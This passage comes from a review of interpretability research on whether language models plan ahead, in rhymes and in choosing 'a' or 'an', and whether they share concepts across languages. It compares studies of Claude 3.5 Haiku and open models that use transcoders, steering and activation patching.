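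Maar and colleagues propose a stricter measure. They remove the last word from a second line that a model has written, then ask the model to complete the line without seeing the first one. If the model had written towards a rhyme, it should produce that rhyme again more often than chance. It would probably complete "His hunger was like a starving" with an animal, though not always a rabbit, but it would probably not complete "Who tried to be helpful and" with "green". Lindsey and colleagues relied on example lines for this part of their argument rather than on such a score.

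### A rhyme, an association or a plan?

The change from "rabbit" to "habit" is evidence that Haiku stores a specific word at the newline, rather than storing only a rhyme and picking the word at the end. Both words fit the rhyme, so a model that had stored only the sound would have had no separate "rabbit" to suppress. There would also have been no reason for the wording before the rhyme to change from a comparison to a plain statement. Qwen models seem to do something closer to storing only the rhyme, since Hanna and Ameisen found that they carry a rhyme forward but show little backward planning in couplets. The rhyme features are also part of Haiku's mechanism, and they may matter more in other poems.

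Some evidence counts against another explanation, that "carrot" made Haiku represent "rabbit" simply because the two words often appear together. The feature would then be a breadcrumb, meaning that it helped predict the next word and only happened to be useful later for the rhyme. But Lindsey and colleagues report that the features were active only on the newline, whereas a plain association should probably appear on "carrot" or soon after it. The path in the graph also starts from the sound of "it", and it leads to "habit" as well as "rabbit", though "habit" has no obvious connection with carrots. Finally, a breadcrumb on the newline should help predict the next word, "His", and a "rabbit" feature seems of little use for that.

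The carrot may well explain why the model produced "rabbit" rather than "habit". That wouldn't count against planning, because a good plan for the line should take its subject into account. Hanna and Ameisen's conditions concern the representation's effects, so they can be met regardless of what activated it.

The interventions may have created some of the behaviour, and this is harder to rule out. Nothing in a poem about moonlight made "green" a likely ending until the researchers injected it. The 70% result therefore shows that Haiku can build a line around a word placed at the newline, but not how often Haiku places one there itself. It would be rather surprising if a model had this ability and never used it, but the 70% result doesn't test that.

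The suppression experiments are better evidence of normal behaviour because they act on features that Haiku activated on its own. Strong negative steering can still put a model in an unnatural state, but steering at other positions had no effect, so strength alone doesn't explain the result. The case for backward planning would be much stronger if Haiku still wrote "like" after equally strong steering of unrelated features, but stopped writing it when a researcher merely set the "rabbit" features to zero.

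Maar and colleagues object that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, and that nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce them. The objection is fair, although the 25 poems are somewhat better evidence than hand-picked examples. The results for the original couplet would be hard to explain without both kinds of planning, but the evidence that Haiku generally writes towards its rhymes is weaker.

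### Planned words in about half the poems

Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they studied. They suggest that their cross-layer transcoder may not have captured features for the planned words in the other poems, or that Haiku may not always plan.

Haiku could be planning nearly every rhyme, with half as a minimum, if the transcoder is missing some of the plans, but half might be close to the true rate for these poems if Haiku sometimes improvises. The transcoder could plausibly miss plans because it fails to capture a good deal of what Haiku's MLPs compute, and a less common rhyme word may have no feature of its own. Improvisation is just as plausible for an easy rhyme, where a model can write almost anything and still find a word to finish with. The graphs don't show which explanation is right, because a plan that the transcoder misses would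 appear only as part of an error node.

A method that doesn't depend on a transcoder could narrow this down. Maar and colleagues average a model's activations at the end of many first lines with one rhyme, do the same for another rhyme, and use the difference between the averages to steer the model. This works for any rhyme with enough example lines, even if a transcoder has no feature for it. But it steers towards a whole family of rhyming words, so it can't show that the model had chosen "rabbit" in particular. It also requires access to activations, which outside researchers don't have for Haiku.

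## Repeating the planning tests on open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Haiku, but they can run similar tests on models with public weights. The results are mostly consistent for simple cases, where a model has to choose one word to fit the next, but conflict for couplets, mainly over backward planning.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, published in April 2026, Hanna and Ameisen first tested about the smallest plan a model could make, which is choosing "a" or "an" to fit a noun it hasn't written yet. They gave Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba, 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". Of these, 105 call for "an".

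A model could do well overall by always writing "a", so the researchers measured recall separately for each article: the share of sentences calling for that article in which the model wrote it. All five models, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (0.6B to 14B), had recall above 0.8 for "a". Only the 14B model passed 0.8 for "an". The 0.6B and 1.7B models always wrote "a", so their recall for "an" was 0, and the 4B and 8B models scored in between.

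In the 14B model's attribution graph, features for "accountant" activate features that promote that word, and these activate features for saying "an". To test this on many sentences, Hanna and Ameisen selected features automatically. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active on the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned noun or had that noun in five of its top ten example texts.

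When they set these features to zero on sentences that a model had got right, the model became less likely to write "an". When they multiplied the features by five on sentences it had got wrong, "an" became much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change did much where the answer was "a", presumably because the models write "a" by default and use the plan only to override it. As a baseline, they made the same changes to equal numbers of randomly chosen active features. Zeroing these occasionally did some harm, but boosting them didn't help.

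The "accountant" feature seems to affect "an" mostly through other features, such as those for saying "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested whether it might instead raise "an" directly, because its output vector happens to point towards that word. They repeated the interventions with the model's other features frozen, which leaves only the direct route. Zeroing the feature then did less damage, and boosting it hurt about as often as it helped.

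The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, in which case it wouldn't need to plan. The researchers address this with sentences like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model must choose "is" or "are" before giving the number. A phrase like "is 1" is much less plausible as a unit, yet features for the number affected the verb in much the same way. The smaller models could do the subtraction, but they often wrote "there are 1 dog" because they didn't use the answer when choosing the verb.

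The other agreement tasks gave weaker results. In Spanish, recall for "la" never rose above 0.6 and the interventions had little effect, mainly because few planning features were active. In Chinese, a noun determines which measure word comes before it, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Swapping the planning features between ten test sentences produced the expected measure word 20% to 52% of the time, generally more often in larger models.

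Maar and colleagues also found that a planned noun affects the article before it in all 23 open models they tested, from 1B to 32B parameters. As they did for rhymes, they steered the models with the difference between two average activations. Here, each average came from 13 questions about one noun, such as "elephant" or "whale". Steering towards "whale" made "a" more common and "an" less common, before the model had produced the noun.

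This seems to conflict with the results for the smallest Qwen-3 models, which never chose "an". The prompts may explain part of the difference, because Maar and colleagues began each one with two worked answers, "a bicycle" and "an airplane", while Hanna and Ameisen gave a single example, which may have made their test harder. The steering vectors could also matter, because they contain everything that differs between the two sets of questions, which might include the article as well as the noun. Hanna and Ameisen's frozen-feature test addresses that kind of problem, but the question-answering experiment had no equivalent.

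Maar and colleagues ran one useful check on this kind of effect. They asked Gemma-3 27B, an open Google model, how many keys were left after 4 of 7 were lost. Steering towards "1" made the model write "is" in 93% of answers and "1" in 58%. When they only added "is" to the prompt, it never wrote "1", so the wrong verb alone can't explain the wrong number. The effect was unusually strong on this question, though. Across the test questions, steering changed the number at most 9% of the time.

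### Fetching the rhyme near the end of the line

A couplet requires the model to look further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics, and each model then wrote a second line for each. They checked the rhymes with a pronouncing dictionary. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

To change the rhyme, the researchers intervened at the end of the first line. They multiplied the features for its rhyme by −3 and set the rhyme features from another couplet to 7 times their values in that couplet. They chose both multipliers by manual search. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is reasonable evidence of forward planning, given how often these models fail to rhyme without intervention.

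Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. In the larger models, the steered line departed from the original sooner than a line produced by ordinary random sampling did. But a different line isn't necessarily a better route to the new rhyme. Suppose the original rhyme is "-ayed" and the new one is "-ight". The researchers tested the route as follows:

1. Take the original second line and the steered one, and remove the last word from each.
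2. Give the model each unfinished line in turn, while steering it towards "-ight".
3. Compare how often it finishes with an "-ight" word.

If Qwen-3 had planned backward, the steered line should have made an "-ight" ending easier to reach. But the model reached the new rhyme about equally often from either line, so the altered words seem to have done little to prepare for it. This is the main evidence against backward planning in Qwen-3's couplets.

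The test could still miss a weak effect. Steering stays on while the model chooses the last word, which may hide a small advantage from the wording. The automatic search also found only some of the rhyme features, so the model may have written the line with parts of the old rhyme still in place. Results for the 8B and 14B models leaned slightly towards backward planning.

The graphs suggest how a model can rhyme without preparing the whole line. In Hanna and Ameisen's account, the rhyme has little influence on how Qwen-3 starts the second line. Later in that line, "near end of line" features become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line, which "end of line" features mark. Attention brings the rhyme features forward from there, and they promote a word with the right sound.

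Several interventions support this. When the researchers boosted the "near end of line" features early in the second line, every model above 0.6B rhymed more than two tokens too soon. One wrote "Beneath the gray lay stray", as if it had reached the end of the line several times. Reversing these features reduced rhyming to below 20% on couplets where the models had always rhymed. Reversing the "end of line" features in the first line had the same effect, and the text stayed fluent. Redirecting the five attention heads that seemed most involved had a smaller effect, so other heads probably carry some of the information.

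The researchers found a few signs of planning over shorter distances. For example, a "say night" feature was active before the 14B model wrote "in the night". The researchers used such features to steer the opening words of simple children's stories. They looked for continuations that contained the feature's word, made sense, and had changed to suit the word, as in "had a recurring dream". Even in the 14B model, only about 10% of continuations met all three conditions.

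### Completing the line without its partner

Maar and colleagues are much more positive about couplets, concluding that implicit planning is a universal mechanism, present even in models with 1B parameters. They tested open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, nearly all in both base and instruction-tuned versions. For each of ten rhyme families, they used 85 first lines to calculate steering vectors and another 20 for testing. They multiplied each vector by 1.5, added it at one token, and kept the layer and position that worked best.

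Most steered models produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the natural one. Only the weakest rhymers, such as the base version of Gemma-3 1B, did much worse. But steering often worked best at the last word of the first line, which makes the result weaker evidence of planning. Changing the representation of "sick" there to resemble that of "pain" may only change which sound the model matches. This would work just as well on a model that chose its rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line.

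The case for backward planning rests on their regeneration test, in which the model completes its own second line without being given the first. In every model, the new last word belonged to the intended rhyme family more often than chance. The researchers estimated chance from how often other rhyme families turned up. The test worked about as well on lines written under steering, with the new rhyme as the target. Gemma-2 9B continued a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", where "golden" helps to set up "light".

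The subject of the poem may account for some of this. A first line that ends in "night" is often about the dark, and a second line about the dark could easily end in "light" without any planning. The chance estimate doesn't correct for that, because it comes from other rhyme families. The steered lines are a better test because the first line keeps its original subject, but a vector taken from poems ending in "night" may also carry some of those poems' subject matter.

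The attention heads behind the effect also look similar to the Qwen-3 circuit. In Gemma-2 9B, two heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they affect the prediction only at some positions, usually near the end of the second line. When the researchers gave only these two heads their activations from steered runs, this recovered 59 to 93% of steering's effect on the next word in four examples. So "golden light" and "in the night" may come from similar mechanisms, which start early enough to prepare a phrase but not a whole line. By contrast, suppressing "rabbit" in Haiku's couplet changed the fourth word of the line.

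The open models also seem to represent a rhyme sound more than a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer the models between "light" and "night", which rhyme, the probability of the target word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2 9B and 50 in Gemma-3 27B. They suggest that planning for a specific word may develop only in larger models.

### Where the model keeps the rhyme

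Lindsey and colleagues could steer Haiku's rhyme only from the newline. Jacopin reported a similar pattern in Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.2 1B, using open CLTs, in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (April 2026). In one prompt, the third line ended in "about" and the fourth stopped just before its rhyme. Jacopin suppressed features for "-out" words and injected a feature for "around" at one token after another. The probability of "around" stayed near 5 in 100 million for injections at every position except the final token of the prompt, where it rose to 0.457.

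The first version of the paper presented this as a replication of Haiku's planning site. According to a July correction, it was a different site, and the newline has no effect in these models. This removes most of the case for planning. At the final token, the rhyme is the next word, so the injected feature can directly make the model output "around", and a model that improvised every rhyme would respond in the same way.

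Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (September 2026), which tested four models of 0.6B to 2.6B parameters with six cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), found that the effect of steering random features also peaks at the final token. Most of these features raised the probability of the word they most promote, though never above about 0.003. Rhyme features raised the probability of a rhyme word much further, to 0.48 in Gemma-2 2B and 0.85 in Llama-3.2 1B. But the position of the peak shows only where steering has the most effect. In the Qwen-3 models, the effects were too weak to change what the model wrote.

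Jacopin also steered the newline while the models wrote the whole next line, which is much closer to the Haiku experiment. The injected word appeared as the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme six words later didn't change.

These features may have been the wrong ones. Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing back from a rhyme the model had written, whereas Jacopin searched for features whose output vectors promote a rhyming word. That search favours features that act at the last step, and it could miss a plan stored in another form. To avoid relying on features, Jacopin also replaced the newline's entire vector, at every layer, with the one from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The newline therefore seems to have almost no effect on rhyme in these small models.

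Larger models don't all behave alike. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, May 2026) tested models of up to 70B parameters from three families. Ma and Rui replaced the vector at one position and one layer with the vector from a couplet with a different rhyme, then counted how often the new line ended in that rhyme. The main comparison used five pairs of couplets, with 20 samples for each.

| Model | Changing the last word of the previous line | Changing the newline | Tested by |
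|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.2 1B | No effect with CLT features | No effect | Jacopin |
| Gemma-2 9B | Changes the rhyme | Changes the rhyme slightly less often | Maar and colleagues |
| Gemma-3 27B | Changes the rhyme in early layers | Changes up to 63% of rhymes | Ma and Rui |
| Qwen-3 32B | Changes the rhyme | Almost no effect | Ma and Rui |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Changes the rhyme | Almost no effect | Ma and Rui |

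In Gemma-3 27B, the effect moves from the last word to the newline at around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of this handoff to five attention heads. Changing only what these heads carried from the last word to the newline produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, close to the 63% from replacing the newline's whole vector. The 63% is a rough figure because it comes from only five pairs (95% interval 48 to 78%). Still, Maar and colleagues used a different method and also found that steering at the newline works in this model, so the handoff seems well supported.

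The Qwen and Llama results show that a model can contain information it doesn't use. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict the coming rhyme word, on average eight tokens ahead. In the largest model of each family, a probe on the newline did clearly better than one on the first word of the next line. In general text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequency. Only Gemma-3 27B responds when the newline changes, although the probe results alone would suggest that all three large models plan there.

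The newline result doesn't show whether a model plans backward, though. Every token of the second line can attend directly to the last word of the first, so a model could write towards its rhyme without copying it to the newline. Gemma-3 27B could also copy the rhyme to the newline but not use it until the end of the line. Ma and Rui measured only the rhyme, not whether the earlier words in the line prepared for it.

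### Size and training

Within a model family, larger models do better on nearly every measure. As Qwen-3 models get larger, forward planning appears before backward planning, and the planning features become more dependable. The 4B and 8B models have far fewer planning features active when they wrongly write "a" than when they correctly write "an", while the 14B model has many in both cases. Maar and colleagues found some planning in their smallest models and much more in the larger ones. In Ma and Rui's probes, Gemma-3's advantage at the newline grew from 0.11 at 1B to 0.38 at 27B.

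Size doesn't reliably predict whether models from different families use the newline. Gemma-2 9B does, but Llama-3.1 70B, which is almost eight times as large, doesn't. Something in the Gemma models' design or training must matter, and none of these studies isolates it. In the April paper, Jacopin suggested that a model needs more than 16 layers to retain a rhyme once it has found one. But that suggestion is based on one model with 16 layers and one with 26, from different companies and with different training data, and Jacopin now calls it a hypothesis in the paper.

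Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning might develop late because, during pretraining, a model is given the correct next token whatever it predicts. If it predicts "a" before "accountant", it never has to continue from that mistake. They suspect that models trained by reinforcement learning on their own output face more pressure to plan. The evidence on later training is mixed. Instruction tuning raised most of Maar and colleagues' scores, but in Qwen-3 it helped with "is" and "are" while making the choice of "an" slightly worse.

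The tests above concern rhyme and grammar. Hanna and Ameisen also mention a 2025 search by Nainani and colleagues for planning circuits in Gemma-2 2B when it writes code. Missing features could hinder such work. Jacopin scanned all 2.5 million features of a CLT for the same model and found none for programming types such as "int" or "bool". The features for "long" were about length and duration. A model could still plan code without such features, but the planning would be hard to see in a graph built from that CLT.

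### Which comparison would settle it

The sharpest disagreement is over backward planning in the Qwen-3 family, where two groups reached different conclusions. Model size can't explain the difference, but the measures probably explain much of it. Maar and colleagues count any result above chance when the model completes the line without its partner. Hanna and Ameisen test whether the altered wording helps a model already pushed strongly towards the new rhyme. A line whose wording only weakly sets up its rhyme could pass the first test and fail the second.

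The interventions also differ. A mean-difference vector includes everything that separates two sets of poems, while the rhyme features cover only the sounds that a transcoder captured. Each group also chose its own scale for steering strength. Jacopin's best setting ranged from 1 to 25 depending on the model and CLT, and in one case injecting a different feature changed the increase in the target word's probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold. A failure at one setting is therefore weak evidence that a model has no plan.

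Someone could separate these explanations by running both interventions on Qwen-3 14B with the same first lines and target rhymes, then applying both tests to every line. If the tests disagreed for both interventions, the dispute would be about what counts as planning. If lines from the mean-difference vectors passed both tests and lines from the features passed neither, the transcoder would probably be missing part of the plan. Adding random vectors of the same length would show how much any change of that size affects the wording. Repeating the experiment on Gemma-3 27B, which also has open transcoders, would show whether planning works differently in a model that uses the newline.

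The scoring should also include lines cut off halfway, because a model that adds "golden" just before "light" has prepared its rhyme only one word ahead. If the first half of a line already made the right rhyme more likely, with the first line hidden and its subject matched, the result would be much closer to what Lindsey and colleagues reported for Haiku.

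## Testing whether languages share internal concepts

If a model has concepts that languages share, it should use the same internal parts for "small" in English and "petit" in French. But it could instead keep a separate set of parts for each language. Its answers wouldn't reveal which it does, because either kind of model could answer correctly in both languages.

The easiest test checks whether the same features are active on a text and its translation. Like a successful probe, a match shows only a correlation. A stronger test takes the representation of a concept from a run in one language, inserts it into a run in another, and checks whether the model can use it there. The hardest test changes one part of a task at a time: the operation (finding an opposite), the content (small) or the language of the answer. A model that stored "the opposite of small, in French" as a single unit would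 fail this test, even if that unit shared some features with its English counterpart.

### Feature overlap across translations

To measure how often features recur across languages, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. They recorded every feature that was active anywhere in each version. For each layer and pair of languages, they then calculated

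overlap = features active in both versions / features active in at least one version

Suppose that, at some layer, an English paragraph activates 100 features and its French translation activates 80, with 60 features in common. Together they activate 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 different features, so the overlap is 60/120 = 0.5.

Two texts can activate some of the same features even if their meanings are unrelated. If a layer had 1,000 features and each text activated 100 of them at random, they would have about 10 in common, giving an overlap of 10/190, or about 0.05. Real texts overlap more than that because nearly all of them contain commas and ordinary grammar. The researchers therefore also measured the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Only overlap above this baseline is evidence that the features represent what the paragraph is about.

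Features in Haiku's first and last layers were highly language-specific, while those in the middle layers were more often shared. This is as expected, since the first layers have to process the words of a particular language and the last ones have to produce them. Haiku's features also overlapped more across languages than a smaller model's did. The difference was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, where similar spellings can't explain it.

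Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, a study first posted in November 2025, found a similar pattern with a different measure. They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over five languages: English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. If p_l is the share of the feature's active text sequences that are in language l, then

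H = −(the sum of p_l · log p_l over the five languages)

They rescaled H to run from 0 to 1. A feature active only in French scores 0, one equally active in all five languages scores 1, and one equally active in French and German but inactive in the other three scores log 2 / log 5, or about 0.43.

The team trained 12-layer models with about 178 million parameters on mixtures in which English made up between 20% and 90% of the data. In every mixture, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. A model trained without English showed the same pattern, but a four-layer model did not. The researchers suggest that a model needs a minimum size to develop the pattern, but they trained the four-layer model on simple children's stories, so size may not be the only reason.

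Feature sharing across languages also depended on the kind of word the model was predicting. In attribution graphs for "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", the middle layers had groups of features active in many languages. When the model had to supply the preposition after "It was a piece", it relied on language-specific features, as one might expect, because prepositions rarely correspond neatly from one language to another.

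### How sharing can be false

A paragraph and its translation often contain the same names, numbers and punctuation marks, and English and French share many spellings. A feature that responds to the token "Paris" may be active on both versions without representing the city. A baseline of unrelated paragraphs can't rule this out, because those paragraphs probably won't mention Paris. Comparing languages with different scripts removes most of the shared spellings, though usually not the digits.

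Serbian offers a cleaner control because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and fixed rules convert one into the other. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) points out that this lets a researcher change the script while keeping the meaning exactly the same. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) compared the features active on the same content in different languages, scripts and wordings. The average overlap was 0.39, against 0.13 for a random baseline. That is hard to explain by shared tokens alone, but the average combines easy comparisons, such as two wordings in one language, with harder ones.

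Harrasse and colleagues found that most features in the lowest layer responded mainly to one token, but some also responded to unrelated tokens in other languages, which made them look multilingual. The researchers reduced this effect by scoring each feature only on the 100 sequences that activated it most.

Some features are shared across languages but don't represent concepts. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined features that were active in at least four of six languages just before a model gave a numerical answer. Many responded to the full stop or colon between the reasoning and the answer. Another responded to the word that introduces the answer, such as "is" in English or "ist" in German. A feature for full stops would also get a nearly perfect score on the measure Harrasse and colleagues used.

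Unrelated paragraphs are a good control for overlap caused by shared punctuation, but not for overlap caused by a shared broad topic. A feature for cooking would be active on a recipe and its translation, and probably not on a random paragraph, even if the model represented every ingredient separately in each language. A stricter baseline would be a different recipe in the second language.

Two graphs can look alike just because their labels match. A researcher might label one feature "size" in an English graph and a different feature "size" in a French graph. Researchers therefore need to count identical features, not matching labels. Labels can also exaggerate how general a feature is. Karne found that features labeled with a meaning missed that meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as in reworded English. They missed it more often when the same Serbian words were written in Cyrillic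 rather than Latin script.

The data used to train the transcoder or autoencoder also matters. If it learns mostly from English text, it may have few features for other languages, and a French sentence may then activate English-trained features because it has no closer ones. Harrasse and colleagues trained their transcoders on equal amounts of all five languages to avoid this bias.

### Grammatical features in many languages

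Grammar is a useful test case because languages can mark the same category with different word endings. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for features that languages share for categories such as number, gender and tense. They studied two open models with 8 billion parameters each: Llama-3-8B, whose training data was mostly English, and Aya-23-8B, which was designed for 23 languages.

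For each grammatical category and language, researchers trained a probe on the model's middle layer. They then estimated which sparse autoencoder features most influenced each probe and kept the top 32. For the same category, different languages shared up to 50% of these features. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it.

Different grammatical categories shared 13.9% of their multilingual features on average, which provides a baseline. But singular number and masculine gender shared 40.6%. Many languages express the two together, as French does in "il", so a feature that looks like a gender feature may partly represent number.

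The probes depended heavily on the shared features. When the researchers removed every feature that was influential in at least two languages, the probes' average performance on Llama fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of those features lowered it nearly as much, to 64%. Some of this sharing could come from a shortage of features for other languages, because the autoencoders were trained mostly on English text, though the researchers checked that they also reconstructed activations from other languages well.

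To test whether the model itself uses the features, the team had Llama translate sentences between English, French, German and Turkish while they changed a single feature. Changing one tense feature could turn a present-tense translation into a past-tense one. Such changes often worked and rarely affected other grammatical categories, but for some categories one feature usually wasn't enough. The researchers also had to adjust the strength of the change for each category and language, often well beyond normal values. Some features that had a large effect on a probe had little effect on the model's writing.

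### Inserting a concept from another language

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested for shared concepts without using features. They copied whole residual-stream vectors between runs of Llama 2 7B, an open model with 32 layers. Each prompt gave five examples of a word and its translation, followed by a new word for the model to translate.

In one experiment, the procedure was:

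1. Run a source prompt that asks for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and record the vector at the last token.
2. Run a target prompt that asks for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon".
3. At one layer of the second run, replace the vector at the last token with the recorded one, and let the model continue.

What the model wrote depended on the layer:

| Layer of the replacement | Answer |
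|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to about 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| About 16 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |

Between layers 12 and 16, the copied vector changed the language of the answer but not its content. The model therefore seems to work out which language to answer in before it brings in the concept. It never answered with the Chinese word for "book", because by the time the vector at the last token contained "book", it also contained the instruction to answer in Italian.

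To get that combination, the team instead replaced the vectors at the last token of the word the model had to translate, starting at a chosen layer and continuing through every later one. When they started at layer 15 or earlier, the model wrote "book" in Chinese. It could therefore use a concept from a German prompt to answer in Chinese.

This result alone doesn't require a shared concept. The model might recognise the inserted vector as a German word and use a separate German-to-Chinese route. The researchers tested this by averaging the vectors for one concept over several languages. If each vector is the sum of a concept part z_C and a language part z_ℓ, then the average over k languages is

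z_C + (the sum of the z_ℓ) / k

Averaging across languages leaves the concept part unchanged if the languages share it. If each language has its own inseparable version of the concept, the average should be a mixture that the model can't use to translate from German to Chinese.

With the averaged vector, the probability of the correct Chinese word stayed high and even rose slightly. Averaging over different prompts in the same two languages brought no such improvement, so the gain came from combining languages. The team found the same improvement in five other models, including Llama 2 70B. They also inserted averaged vectors into prompts that asked for a definition. Llama 2 7B defined the concept about as well as when the prompt contained the word itself, so the averaged vectors also worked outside translation.

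Shared tokens can't easily explain these results, because the researchers scored the first token of each answer and compared sets of words with no first tokens in common. One weakness of the averaging test is that Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer, so the average included a vector taken from the Chinese word. The earlier replacement, from a German prompt that asked for Italian, didn't have this problem.

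### When shared concepts appear in training

A model might first learn separate concepts for each language and merge them later. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues tested this in *When Meanings Meet* (January 2026). They repeated the averaging experiment on EuroLLM-1.7B, a small open model trained mainly on European languages, using 26 copies saved at different points in its training.

The researchers also used stricter controls. They took 256 pairs of nouns from human translations, and the two nouns in each pair had no words in common in any of the languages. They excluded English and both languages of the target prompt from the averages, and they required the whole word to be right, because different words, such as "organ" and "organizer", may begin with the same token.

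For most pairs of languages, inserting the averaged concept produced the right word at least as often as ordinary translation, even early in training. If the languages had started with separate concepts, the averages should have failed at first. The team also inserted concepts from a prompt that only copied an English word. These worked best at first when the answer was in English, but when it was in Russian or Chinese, they did no better than the averages from other languages, and sometimes worse. The researchers concluded that language-specific concepts don't strongly precede shared ones.

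"Early" is a rough term here. EuroLLM was trained on 4 trillion tokens, so the 26 saved copies of the model are about 150 billion tokens apart on average. Separate concepts for each language could have formed and merged before the first copy was saved.

A shared concept is only useful if the model can turn it into a word in the right language. Inserting concepts improved translations into English the most, then Chinese, then Russian, the same order as their shares of the training data. In the last tenth of training, translation improved for several languages with little data, including Finnish and Estonian. By then, the developers had added text aligned across many languages, whereas earlier aligned text had mostly paired each language with English. That may have helped, but they had also raised the share of high-quality text from 9% to 34%.

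Körner and colleagues changed how they interpreted the gains after having native speakers check the answers. The French word "avocat" can mean lawyer or avocado. In ordinary translation, EuroLLM sometimes translated it as "avocado", but it produced "attorney" after the researchers inserted the averaged concept. It copied "tour" unchanged into English but wrote "tower" after the insertion. So the averages seem to have removed ambiguity or discouraged copying, rather than making the model better at translating. The same effect may explain part of the improvement that Dumas and colleagues saw.

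Many wrong answers were close in meaning to the right one, such as "dress" for "skirt". The method worked less well for rare words, and neither team tested much beyond simple nouns. Dumas and colleagues mention the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, as a concept that might behave differently.

Individual features seem to become shared more gradually. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared the ten most influential features in each language at different points in the training of BLOOM-1B, another small multilingual model. The overlap grew during training and was highest among languages with the same script, such as English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Arabic and Hindi shared fewer features, but they also had less training data, so script may not be the reason. In a later comparison, Arabic (5% of the data) shared more features than Hindi (2%), even though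 Hindi is distantly related to the European languages and Arabic isn't. This suggests that the amount of data matters, but it is only one comparison.

These results may be compatible with early sharing in EuroLLM. A model could share enough between languages to translate a noun long before its most influential features are mostly the same across them. The two studies also used different models and tasks.

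### Changing operation, content and language separately

The antonym experiment in Claude 3.5 Haiku combines feature overlap with the hardest test. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, then compared the attribution graphs for the three prompts.

All three graphs had the same general structure, with features for smallness, antonyms and "large". Other features tracked the language of the prompt, partly from the opening quotation mark before the answer. Together, the "large" features and the language features promoted the word for "big" in that language. The prompts shared no content words, so matching tokens can't explain why the smallness features recurred.

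The groups the researchers described as multilingual contained 27 features. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Pruning removes active features that have little influence, so the model seems to have had most of these features available in each language but relied on them to different degrees. The researchers chose these groups for their role in a multilingual explanation, so 20 out of 27 isn't an estimate of how much Haiku shares across languages in general.

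To test the explanation, the team made three swaps in the original model.

To change the operation, the researchers suppressed the antonym features at the last token and added synonym features from an English prompt that asked for a synonym of "small". Haiku then gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. The "large" features weakened, while the features earlier in the path didn't change.

To change the content, the researchers replaced the features for small size with features for heat at the word for "small". They took the heat features from an English prompt about the opposite of "hot". Haiku then answered with the opposite of "hot" in English, French or Chinese, matching the language of the prompt.

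Researchers replaced the early features that identify the prompt's language with those for another language. Haiku still gave the opposite of "small", but in the new language.

The first two swaps are particularly good evidence of sharing because all the inserted features came from English prompts. Haiku combined the English synonym features with content and language information from the Chinese prompt. If it handled antonyms and synonyms separately in each language, those features should have done little in Chinese or pushed it towards an English word.

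The operation swap required an unnaturally strong intervention. The researchers set the synonym features to six times their activation in the original synonym prompt. The answer began to change at about four times that activation, fairly consistently across the three languages. The usual doubts about strong interventions apply, but it would be surprising if three separate mechanisms all began to change the answer at about the same strength.

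The graphs also leave out an important step because they hold attention patterns fixed. The antonym features seem to lead from "small" to "large" by changing where attention heads attend. The interventions are evidence that the antonym features are shared, but not that the attention heads work the same way in each language.

Harrasse and colleagues found that the separation was less clean in their much smaller models. Features in the last layers, some of them active on more than half of all tokens in a language, largely determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced one language's features with another's, words in the new language ranked much higher. Getting the right word usually required more changes or a search for the best strength for the change.

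The researchers also studied an antonym task that asked for the opposite of "men". In the model trained on 90% English, the Arabic prompt failed to activate a group of features for men and women that was active for most of the other languages, and the model got the answer wrong. Adding that group produced the right answer, so a model can have shared features that work for a language even when a prompt in that language fails to activate them. The researchers partly blame the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. It often breaks Arabic words into fragments, which the first few layers have to reassemble before the model can connect the word to a shared concept.

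## Testing whether the shared concepts are English

A feature that is active on both "small" and "petit" is shared, but it could still be an English feature. A model trained mostly on English could use English as a pivot language, translating other languages into it, working out the answer, and translating the answer back.

Researchers have proposed three accounts of what happens in the middle layers. The model may work in English, choosing an English word internally and then translating it. The concepts may belong to no language but lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. Or the concepts may be multilingual, with English only the default output language.

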